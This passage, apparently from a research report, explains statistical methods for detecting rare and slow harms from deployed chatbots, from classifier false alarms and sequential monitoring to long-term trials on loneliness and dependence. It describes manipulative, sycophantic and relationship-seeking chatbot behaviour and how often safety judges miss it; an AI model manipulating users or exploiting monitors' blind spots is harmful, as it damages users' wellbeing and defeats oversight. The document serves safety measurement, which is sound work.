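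If a team finds no cases in *n* conversations, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 conversations with no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases per million conversations.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, applied the rule to Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the upper bound on the share of all conversations in which it failed to offer them when they were needed is 3/600, or 0.5%.

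Only six conversations tested the safeguard. It failed in none of them, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The researchers also used a language model to pick out candidates from a larger set of 20,000 conversations, and found three in which a user disclosed self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources. If those were the only failures, they occurred in 0.015% of the conversations, and a random sample of 600 would include none of them about 91% of the time.

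Measuring a rate takes many more conversations than finding one case. Precision depends mainly on the number of cases, and a team needs about 100 cases to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value. At a rate of 0.076%, that means about 126,000 conversations. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise from one month to the next, the team would need about 570,000 conversations each month.

These figures hold only if every label is correct and the conversations are independent, and conversations with the same person usually aren't. If each sampled user contributes 20 conversations, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, 4,000 conversations contain about as much information as 600 independent ones. Sampling one conversation per user avoids this, but the team then has to give heavy users more weight to estimate the share of all conversations that involve the harm.

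### Why most flags are wrong

At this scale, a classifier has to do most of the work. Its sensitivity, in the usual medical sense, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the harm occurs in 0.1% of a million conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

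| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. The classifier rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are 999 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%. A specificity of 99.9% would raise the share to 47%, and 99.99% would raise it to 90%.

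*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures every day what share of the content people view breaks its rules, using a language model to label the content. Its engineers write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. They are also suspicious of sudden rises in the measured rate, because when a harm is rare, labelling errors can raise the figure much more easily than lower it.

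The judge that Stamatis and colleagues used had a specificity of 99.2%, and six of its eleven flags in the random sample of conversations were correct. Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm occurred in 1% of those conversations. If they had occurred in 0.1%, about one in ten of the judge's flags would have been correct.

Judges do much worse on manipulation itself. For *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had two small models write responses with and without ten kinds of "hidden intention", such as emotional manipulation, false claims of consensus and covert advertising. They made the manipulation obvious and kept each instance within a single response, so it should have been easier to detect than in real use. When they told GPT-4.1 which kind to look for, it wrongly flagged 10% of the clean responses and missed 12% of the manipulative ones. If 0.1% of responses were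 manipulative, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct.

A provider looking for a new kind of manipulation can't tell the judge exactly what to look for. Without that information, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 19% of clean responses and missed 20% of manipulative ones. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% but missed 27%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrongly flagged only 3% but missed 52%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct, because a response could contain manipulation it wasn't written to contain. But these error rates are still far too high for detecting a harm as rare as one in 1,000. The ten categories also include insecure code and excessive refusals, which most people wouldn't call manipulation.

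A provider can choose how many false alarms it gets by changing the score at which the classifier raises a flag. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold using conversations that people have already labelled, so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. The method guarantees this only if the labelled conversations resemble those in use, and it doesn't limit how many harms the monitor misses. In the paper's experiments, monitors caught nearly all harmful responses when the classifier had been trained on similar data, but fewer than 80% when they relied on a general safety classifier.

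The tested limits on false alarms started at 5%, which is fine for common failures. But if only 0.1% of conversations were harmful, about 98% of alarms would be wrong at that limit, even if the monitor caught 90% of harms. To guarantee a limit of 0.1% with the simpler method, a provider would need at least 999 labelled safe conversations, and 999 would be enough only if none of them set off an alarm.

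Long conversations and always-on devices make false alarms even more common. If a voice judge checks every turn and wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Under the same assumptions, glasses that offered 300 harmless prompts a day would set off at least one false alarm on 95% of days.

A flag that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. A reviewer reading flagged conversations would find a real case in about one of every 12, instead of one of every 1,000. But a provider shouldn't report the number of flags as the number of harms, or automatically restrict a user's account because of a single flag.

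### Correcting the count

In the example, the classifier flags 1.089% of conversations, almost eleven times the true rate. If the provider knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, that gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The numerator subtracts the flags that harmless conversations would produce, and the denominator allows for the harms the classifier misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language-model judges and adds confidence intervals.

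The arithmetic is exact, but a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. Suppose the provider assumes 99% when the real figure is 99.1%. The classifier then flags 0.989% of conversations, and the formula gives (0.00989 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about −0.012%, even though 1,000 people in the million conversations came to harm. If the real specificity is 98.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, more than twice the true rate of 0.1%.

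The provider would need people to label about 38,000 harmless conversations to know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured prevalence, so the provider badly needs the correction but can't rely on it.

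The error rates can also change from one product to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a researcher measures a judge's errors on one model's answers and uses them to correct the results for another. It summarises the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This number is the denominator in the correction, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. In one comparison, the shared correction made the better model appear worse, with high confidence.

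Fiedler's judges marked exam answers, but a provider could easily make the same mistake when measuring manipulation. It might measure a judge's errors on text chats, use them to correct the figures for voice, and conclude that voice is safer. The difference could come entirely from how well the judge understands speech.

### Using human labels where they help most

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct the judge. The provider takes the judge's average over all conversations and subtracts its average error on a random sample that people have also labelled. Suppose people label 10,000 conversations and find ten harmful ones, while the judge flags 109 of the same conversations. The judge has overcounted by 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting that from its average over all conversations, 1.089%, gives about 0.1%.

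Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one in large samples. It can still be too imprecise for a rare harm. In the example, its 95% interval extends about 0.2 percentage points either way and includes zero. The ten cases that people found give an interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% without the judge's labels. Adding the million automatic labels therefore made the estimate less precise, because they included thousands of false alarms.

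A tuned version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Here it would give them a weight of about 8% and make the interval about 4% narrower than the one from the human labels alone. Prediction-powered methods help much more when the harm is common or the judge is very good.

The provider can do better by choosing which conversations people read. Suppose it uses 5,000 of its 10,000 human labels on flagged conversations and 5,000 on the rest. In the first group, reviewers should find about 413 harms, which implies about 900 among all the flagged conversations, give or take 80. In the second group, they will probably find none, in which case the classifier could have missed up to about 590 harms, by the rule of three. The total is between roughly 820 and 1,570, or 0.08% to 0.16% of all conversations. Most of the remaining uncertainty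 is about the harms the classifier missed, which may well include kinds of manipulation it wasn't designed to detect.

Pinterest uses a more flexible version of this idea. Its system is more likely to sample content that many people saw and to which a safety model gives a high risk score. It then weights each item to correct for this uneven sampling, so risky content doesn't inflate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times for the same number of labels.

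Favoring high-risk items too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In one simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide when the system used the fourth power of the risk score instead of the score itself. The system then rarely samples items with low scores, so any that turn out to be harmful get a very large weight in the estimate. This could happen often with manipulation by voice, because a text classifier would give a low score to a conversation that puts pressure on someone only through its tone.

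Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, choose each item to label based on the previous answers. Their original uncertainty formula sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few labels, so they added a correction. They also found that, in some cases, choosing items this way made the estimate less precise than simpler methods did. For a harm with only a handful of known cases, a fixed labelling plan with some purely random checks is probably safer.

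### Checking the figures every day

Suppose a provider compares each day's rate with the normal one and raises an alarm if a significance test gives a p-value below 5%. When nothing is wrong, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days. Splitting the data also adds false alarms, and a team that tests 40 countries or subjects separately should expect two a day.

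If the provider adds each day's data to a running total and tests that total daily, the results overlap, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but an ordinary test will still eventually raise one. The provider could instead use a much stricter test, with a 0.014% chance of a false alarm each day, which keeps the chance of any false alarm over a year of daily checks at about 5%. But it would have to decide in advance how many checks to make, and it would miss more real changes.

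A confidence sequence lets the provider check as often as it likes. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

An imaginary bet shows how a provider can detect a rare harm. Suppose the normal rate of harm is 0.1% and the provider fears that it has doubled. The provider starts with a stake of 1 and updates it each time a person labels another randomly chosen conversation. It multiplies the stake by 2 if the conversation is harmful and by 0.998/0.999, a reduction of about 0.1%, if it is harmless. Each factor is the probability of that result at a harm rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at 0.1%.

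If the rate is still 0.1%, the bet is fair, because 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The provider can therefore check the stake after every conversation and raise the alarm at 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. If the rate has doubled, the stake will take roughly 8,000 labelled conversations to reach 20, including about 16 harmful ones.

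To build a confidence sequence, the provider makes bets like this against every possible rate and keeps the rates that the bets haven't yet ruled out. The resulting interval is wider at any given moment than an ordinary confidence interval, and any noise the provider adds to protect privacy widens it further.

Pinterest's simpler system compares seven-day averages and alerts staff when the change exceeds a threshold for that kind of content. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from the average level. After an alert, the team runs the judge again on the same sample and asks experts to check the items that contributed most to the rise. These checks don't limit the total number of false alarms over a year as a confidence sequence would, but they let the company catch false alarms before acting.

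### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a confidence sequence with a mixture of human and model labels. They presented the method at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. It works as follows:

1. Before release, the provider measures the normal rate of failure on labelled data and calculates an upper bound on it.
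2. At each step after release, people label a small sample and a model labels a larger one.
3. The provider estimates the current rate as the model's average on the larger sample, plus a correction for the model's error on the human-labelled sample. The method gives the model's labels less weight if they have recently been a poor guide to the human ones.
4. It averages these estimates over all the steps since monitoring began, and uses a confidence sequence to put a lower bound on the true average.
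5. It sounds an alarm if that lower bound exceeds the upper bound from before release plus a tolerance, which is the amount of deterioration the provider is willing to accept.

Suppose the upper bound before release is 2% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point. The alarm then goes off when the lower bound since release passes 3%. An average of 3.5% since release isn't enough if the lower bound is only 2.8%. The human labels correct the model's average error, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the model's judgments are inaccurate, though inaccurate judgments make detection slower.

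In the language-model experiment, the researchers monitored how often a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions wrongly. At each step they used one human label and 15 model labels. From step 200 they introduced questions that it couldn't answer. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using human labels alone, so the model labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

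A better labelling model helped more. Across five models, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 with the weakest to step 450 with GPT-4.1. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high if an alarm means withdrawing a product. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

Wrong answers are also much more common than one in 1,000. With one human label per step, 500 steps would have only a 39% chance of including a case of a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. To monitor such a harm, a provider would need many more human labels or a judge with very few false positives.

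The running average causes another delay. Suppose the rate of harm is 0.1% for 200 days, then doubles to 0.2%, and the provider tolerates a rise to 0.15%. The average doesn't reach 0.15% until day 400, even if the provider measures every conversation perfectly. If the rate had doubled on day 20, the average would have reached the limit on day 40. The delay is therefore longest when a product changes after a long period of low harm, such as when an assistant gets a new voice after a year.

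Zhang and colleagues chose the average to detect lasting deterioration rather than brief spikes. A provider could restart the average whenever it updates the model, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. The provider would therefore have to divide its total allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

### Methods from drug safety

All these methods need a sample of conversations. A regulator or outside researcher may have only reports of harm, without knowing how many people used the product. Drug regulators have the same problem. One of their tools, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular side effect with the same share for other drugs.

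For an assistant, an investigator could compare reports about voice with reports about text:

| | Reports of pressure to spend money | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Text | 60 | 12,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 2.0 / 0.5 = 4, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 6.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean voice users are four times as likely to come under pressure. If 1 million people use voice and 1.5 million use text, both groups produce 40 such reports per million users. In that case, the ratio is 4 only because text users send more reports about everything else.

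The method assumes that, apart from the harm being studied, reports about the two products have a similar mix of causes. A software fault that caused 6,000 extra reports about voice would lower the ratio to 1, because the same 40 reports would then be 0.5% of 8,000. A news story about manipulative voices could raise the ratio without any change in the product. Under-reporting matters less if voice and text users under-report the same kinds of problem to the same degree.

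Health authorities also monitor some new vaccines sequentially, using medical records instead of waiting for reports. They choose a possible side effect and a period after the injection in which it could plausibly occur. From past records or a comparison group, they calculate how many cases to expect if the vaccine doesn't change the risk. As new records arrive, often every week, they compare the expected number with the actual one. They set the alarm threshold in advance to keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole programme at, say, 5%.

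Suppose the authorities expect 10 cases by a certain week and find 20. If cases occur independently, that result is about 48 times as likely if the vaccine doubles the rate as if it has no effect. The calculation is close to the betting method, except that the authorities usually don't fix the size of the suspected increase beforehand. They use whichever increase fits the data best, and set the threshold to allow for this.

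This method suits vaccines unusually well because each injection has a known date, doctors record serious illnesses whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine, and past records show how common those illnesses normally are. But someone who talks to an AI assistant every day has no single date of exposure, and doctors don't record cases of manipulation by an assistant.

A bank could come closer than most companies to detecting manipulation by its voice assistant. It could count the customers who move money after talking to the assistant and reverse the decision within 14 days, then compare voice users with customers randomly assigned to use text. The bank would have a dated record of each reversal, and the text group would show how many reversals to expect without voice. But the count would include people who changed their minds for good reasons, and it would miss anyone who never realised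 that the assistant had manipulated them.

### Looking for rare behaviour before release

Testers can also look for some rare behaviours without waiting for users to encounter them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the probability that each test question produces a particular bad response. A few questions are much riskier than the rest, and the highest probability found grows predictably as testers try more questions. By extrapolating this pattern, the researchers could forecast whether behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry would appear across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

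The forecast assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did, so it is better at predicting the effect of adding users to a product than the effect of adding a new microphone.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies the rare responses to a single prompt. If a response has a one in a million chance of occurring, a tester using ordinary sampling needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Importance sampling instead draws responses from an altered distribution in which that response is common, then weights each one to correct for the change. If the response occurs one time in ten in the altered distribution, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a case, so a hundred occurrences in 1,000 attempts give the correct estimate of one in a million.

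To produce such responses, the method cuts an existing response at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours high scores for the behaviour of interest and accounts for how likely the model is to write that text. Repeating this many times leads towards responses that the model would rarely produce by chance. Outside testers could use the method because it needs only the model's responses, not access to its internals.

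Dorman and colleagues tried the method on a very small model that writes children's stories, looking for text that was unusually hard to read. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with about the same number of generated words. They acknowledge that more computation might still change some estimates for the rarest responses substantially, though probably not by a factor of ten.

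Many of the hardest texts the search found were nonsense, such as a name followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru". The readability formula counts letters per word, so a very long non-word gets a very high score. A search for manipulative responses could fail in the same way, by finding text that scores highly with the judge but wouldn't influence anybody.

The researchers did not test the method on harm, long conversations or speech. The method works best with a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to the target behaviour, since a yes-or-no score gives the search little guidance. To look for manipulation by voice, a developer would need to score how much pressure the delivery puts on a listener, which the audio judges tested so far can't do reliably.

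## How can a harm that builds over months be detected?

A provider can detect a slow harm by following the same people for months and comparing them with people who don't have the product. It should assign people to the two groups at random. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so without random assignment the provider could mistake loneliness that was already there for an effect of the chatbot. The randomised trials so far have mostly lasted a few weeks, and the year-long studies weren't randomised.

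### Why a slow harm needs different evidence

Checking more conversations helps find a rare harm, but a slow harm may not be visible in any single conversation. Suppose the bank's assistant is slightly too agreeable with the divorced woman who talks to it every evening. A reviewer would pass each conversation, but after six months she may have stopped asking her sister for advice and lost confidence in her own judgement.

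*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues at Google, 2026) contrasts a snapshot with a trend. If a user mentions signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation, they may just be curious about the subject, but one mention a week for ten weeks may point to a more serious problem. The amount of text is similar in both cases, so a reviewer needs the dates and a way to link one person's sessions, which reduces that person's privacy.

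Even a clear trend doesn't show what caused it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. If a provider finds that its heaviest users are lonely, they may have been lonely before they started using the product.

Repeated surveys help only partly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. They also tracked major life events such as breakups, according to The Star's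 *Lonely?* (2026), but no survey can cover everything that might make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

The same problem affects a study of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier. The researchers think chatbots may have displaced human company. But they measured the later chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so someone who lost a close friend between the two surveys could show the same pattern even if the chatbot caused none of it.

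Mitchell and colleagues describe the choice of method as a trade-off. Field studies like these capture natural use on a large scale but can't establish causes. Randomised trials can establish causes, but they are usually short, people drop out, and knowing that researchers are watching may change how participants behave. Simulated users expose nobody to harm, but they become less realistic over long periods and can't reveal a risk that is absent from the model's training data.

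### The 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI

The main trial comparing voice with text was part of OpenAI and MIT's research on attachment. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot:

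- **Text**, with ChatGPT's usual behaviour.
- **Neutral voice**, with instructions to be professional and emotionally distant.
- **Engaging voice**, with instructions to be warmer and more expressive.

They also assigned each person a type of conversation. Some chose their own topics, some received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were grateful for, and others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. This made nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

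The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with someone's life). The table shows the main differences in final scores, adjusted for earlier scores and, in the first three columns of results, for daily time with the chatbot.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | One standard deviation more daily time |
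|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Voice users did slightly better than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. This advantage shrank with longer use, especially for the neutral voice. People who used that voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than text users with similar usage time. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were also associated with greater dependence, so a provider that looked for dependence only in emotional conversations could miss some of it.

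All these differences are small. The standard deviation of participants' loneliness scores was 0.77 points at the start, so a difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The trial also can't isolate the effect of sound, because the instructions for the two voices changed what the chatbot said as well as how it said it, and people in the voice groups could also type to it.

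Every group used a chatbot. Participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so the adjusted results may miss a change in the first few days.

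### Why holding time constant is risky

The researchers assigned participants text or one of two voices at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. The assigned version probably changed how long people talked, so it is risky to hold time constant in the analysis.

Adjusting for time spent talking can remove part of the harm from the estimate. Suppose a voice directly lowers dependence by 0.04 points but also leads people to talk two minutes longer each day, and each extra minute raises dependence by 0.05 points. Overall, the voice raises dependence by 0.06 points, but an analysis that holds talking time constant would show a fall of 0.04 points.

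People in different groups who talk for the same time may also differ in other ways. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness. In an ordinary month, people talk for four minutes a day by text or six by voice, and in a bad month they talk for six minutes by text or eight by voice. Among people who talk for six minutes, all the text users are having a bad month and all the voice users an ordinary one, so voice will seem to protect people from loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start won't fix this if the bad month began later.

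A provider deciding whether to launch a voice should compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked. This comparison measures the total effect of the launch, including the effect of any extra use the voice leads to. The link between longer use and worse outcomes is weaker evidence, because people chose how long to talk.

Phang and colleagues show how confusing such links can be. In the same trial, people who socialised less at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and longer use was associated with a decline in socialising (−0.22). Yet people who socialised little at the start tended to socialise more by the end. This may be regression to the mean, since someone who answers a survey in an unusually lonely week will probably score better a month later, whatever they do in between.

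### What happened to the heaviest voice users

Regression to the mean is a bigger problem in the other half of that research. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months. For each day, they calculated the share of a person's conversations that contained a given emotional cue, then fitted a straight line to see whether that share was rising or falling. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half the group.

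For most users, the share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell. It rose for a small number of users, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the increase.

This is less reassuring than it looks because people entered the group by being among the 1,000 heaviest users on a particular day. Suppose the divorced woman usually talks to the assistant for half an hour a day but talks for five hours on the day of a court hearing. If she enters the study because of that day, her later use will almost certainly be lower, and her conversations will probably be less emotional too. The line would slope downwards even if she became more dependent on the assistant over the year.

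Selecting heavy users still makes sense for finding people at risk. To measure a trend, however, a provider should choose people by their use in one period and start measuring in a later one. It should also follow a random sample of ordinary users, since some of them will become heavy users during the study. The 14-day minimum is also a problem because it excludes anyone who stopped early, perhaps because the product upset them.

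### Other trials from 2025 and 2026

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a model's internal activity to make the model more or less "relationship-seeking", for example in how much it expressed emotion or showed personal interest in the user. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

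In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the model 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the same month, people became sadder when their conversations ended for the week, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A trial that measured only how much people liked the model would have missed this. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may not be a steady rise that would continue for months.

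Kirk and colleagues found no effect of relationship-seeking chatbots on users' emotional health over four weeks. The 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a larger average effect over that period is unlikely. But for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less.

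In a three-week trial, a sycophantic chatbot slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group with no assigned chatbot. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, so data on their daily activities might not have revealed a problem. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on one of the main outcomes, how well people felt others understood them.

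Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the researchers suggest that it may have replaced small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

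This is the closest of these trials to a holdback group, but its result is fragile. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Surveying people several times made the estimate more precise, but small studies that barely detect an effect tend to exaggerate its size. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depended on it most may not have joined.

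According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a six-week study found that a wellness chatbot improved students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't receive the app. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot may help more than no app and still help less than texting a person.

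### Designs for a product already in use

A provider with millions of users could run much longer studies than these. In the simplest, it would withhold a new voice from one group of users for, say, a year. It would survey both this holdback group and the users offered the voice before the launch and every few months afterwards. It would have to compare everyone offered the voice, including those who never use it, with everyone in the holdback group.

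If the company doesn't want to withhold a feature for a year, it can randomise the order of release. For example, it could randomly divide 40,000 users into four groups and give them the voice in January, March, May and July. In April, it could compare the two groups that have the voice with the two still waiting. Holidays and news stories would affect all four groups alike. After July, every group has the voice, so the company can only compare people who have had it for longer with people who have had it for less time. To find a harm that appears suddenly after a year, it would still need a holdback group.

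Comparing people with their own earlier selves removes differences that don't change, such as a lifelong tendency to feel lonely. It doesn't remove the effect of a divorce or a dark winter, so it works best with a randomised holdback group. Suppose average loneliness rises from 2.20 to 2.30 among people with the voice and from 2.20 to 2.26 in the holdback group. The voice then accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.10 rise.

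Time-to-event analysis suits harms that can be dated, such as the first time a customer reverses an investment they made after talking to the assistant. Suppose 1,000 customers start using it. In the first month, 20 of them (2%) reverse an investment, and another 480 stop using the assistant at the end of the month. In the second month, 20 of the remaining 500 (4%) reverse an investment. The usual method multiplies the monthly chances of avoiding the event, 0.98 × 0.96, which gives 94.1%, so the estimated risk over two months is 5.9%. Dividing the 40 reversals by the original 1,000 customers would give only 4%, because it treats the 480 who left as if the provider had watched them for both months.

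The monthly rate has also doubled. The assistant's influence might be growing, or cautious customers might have left while impulsive ones stayed. The provider would need to check whether the rate rose in the holdback group too.

Consent may limit these designs. Phang and colleagues believe users should knowingly opt into any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. A holdback group raises less concern than a trial of a deliberately clingy chatbot, because its members keep the product they already had.

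### How many people a study needs

Suppose a provider wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *d* is the difference in standard deviations, the number of people it needs in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group. The table shows how quickly that number grows in less ideal conditions.

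| Situation | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.1, and everyone completes the study | 1,570 |
| The same, but 30% drop out | 2,240 |
| The same, but 61% drop out, as in the 28-day trial | 4,060 |
| Everyone completes the study, but only 40% of those offered the voice use it | 9,800 |
| Everyone completes the study, but the voice affects only 2% of people, by 0.5 each | 157,000 |

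In the fourth row, a difference of 0.1 among people who use the voice becomes 0.04 among everyone offered it. In the last row, the average difference is only 0.01. It may therefore take a very large provider, or a study that recruits people at high risk, to detect a harm that is both slow and rare.

Measuring people before the study as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves that number, from 1,570 to about 800.

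A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is barely noticeable for one person, but it can matter across a large population. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 5% of people are above the threshold for severe loneliness, raising everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations increases that share to about 6.1%, which is 1.1 million more people among 100 million users.

### People who leave, model updates and spillover

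Dropout makes a study less precise and can bias its result. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks left before the final survey, compared with 26% of those who gave it up for one day. The bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group, which may explain the gap. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly those who felt fine, those who remained would look lonelier, and giving up AI would seem more helpful than it was. The researchers reweighted the data for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured.

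In the 28-day trial, more than 60% of those enrolled are missing from the results. The researchers excluded people who skipped three days in a row, wrote very little or used the wrong version. The groups ended up similar in size, but the people who kept using a neutral voice for a month may differ from those who kept using an engaging one.

A provider has an advantage here, because it can keep studying users after they leave the product. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI. If a provider surveys only active users, it will miss anyone who quit because the assistant made them miserable, and average wellbeing may appear to improve.

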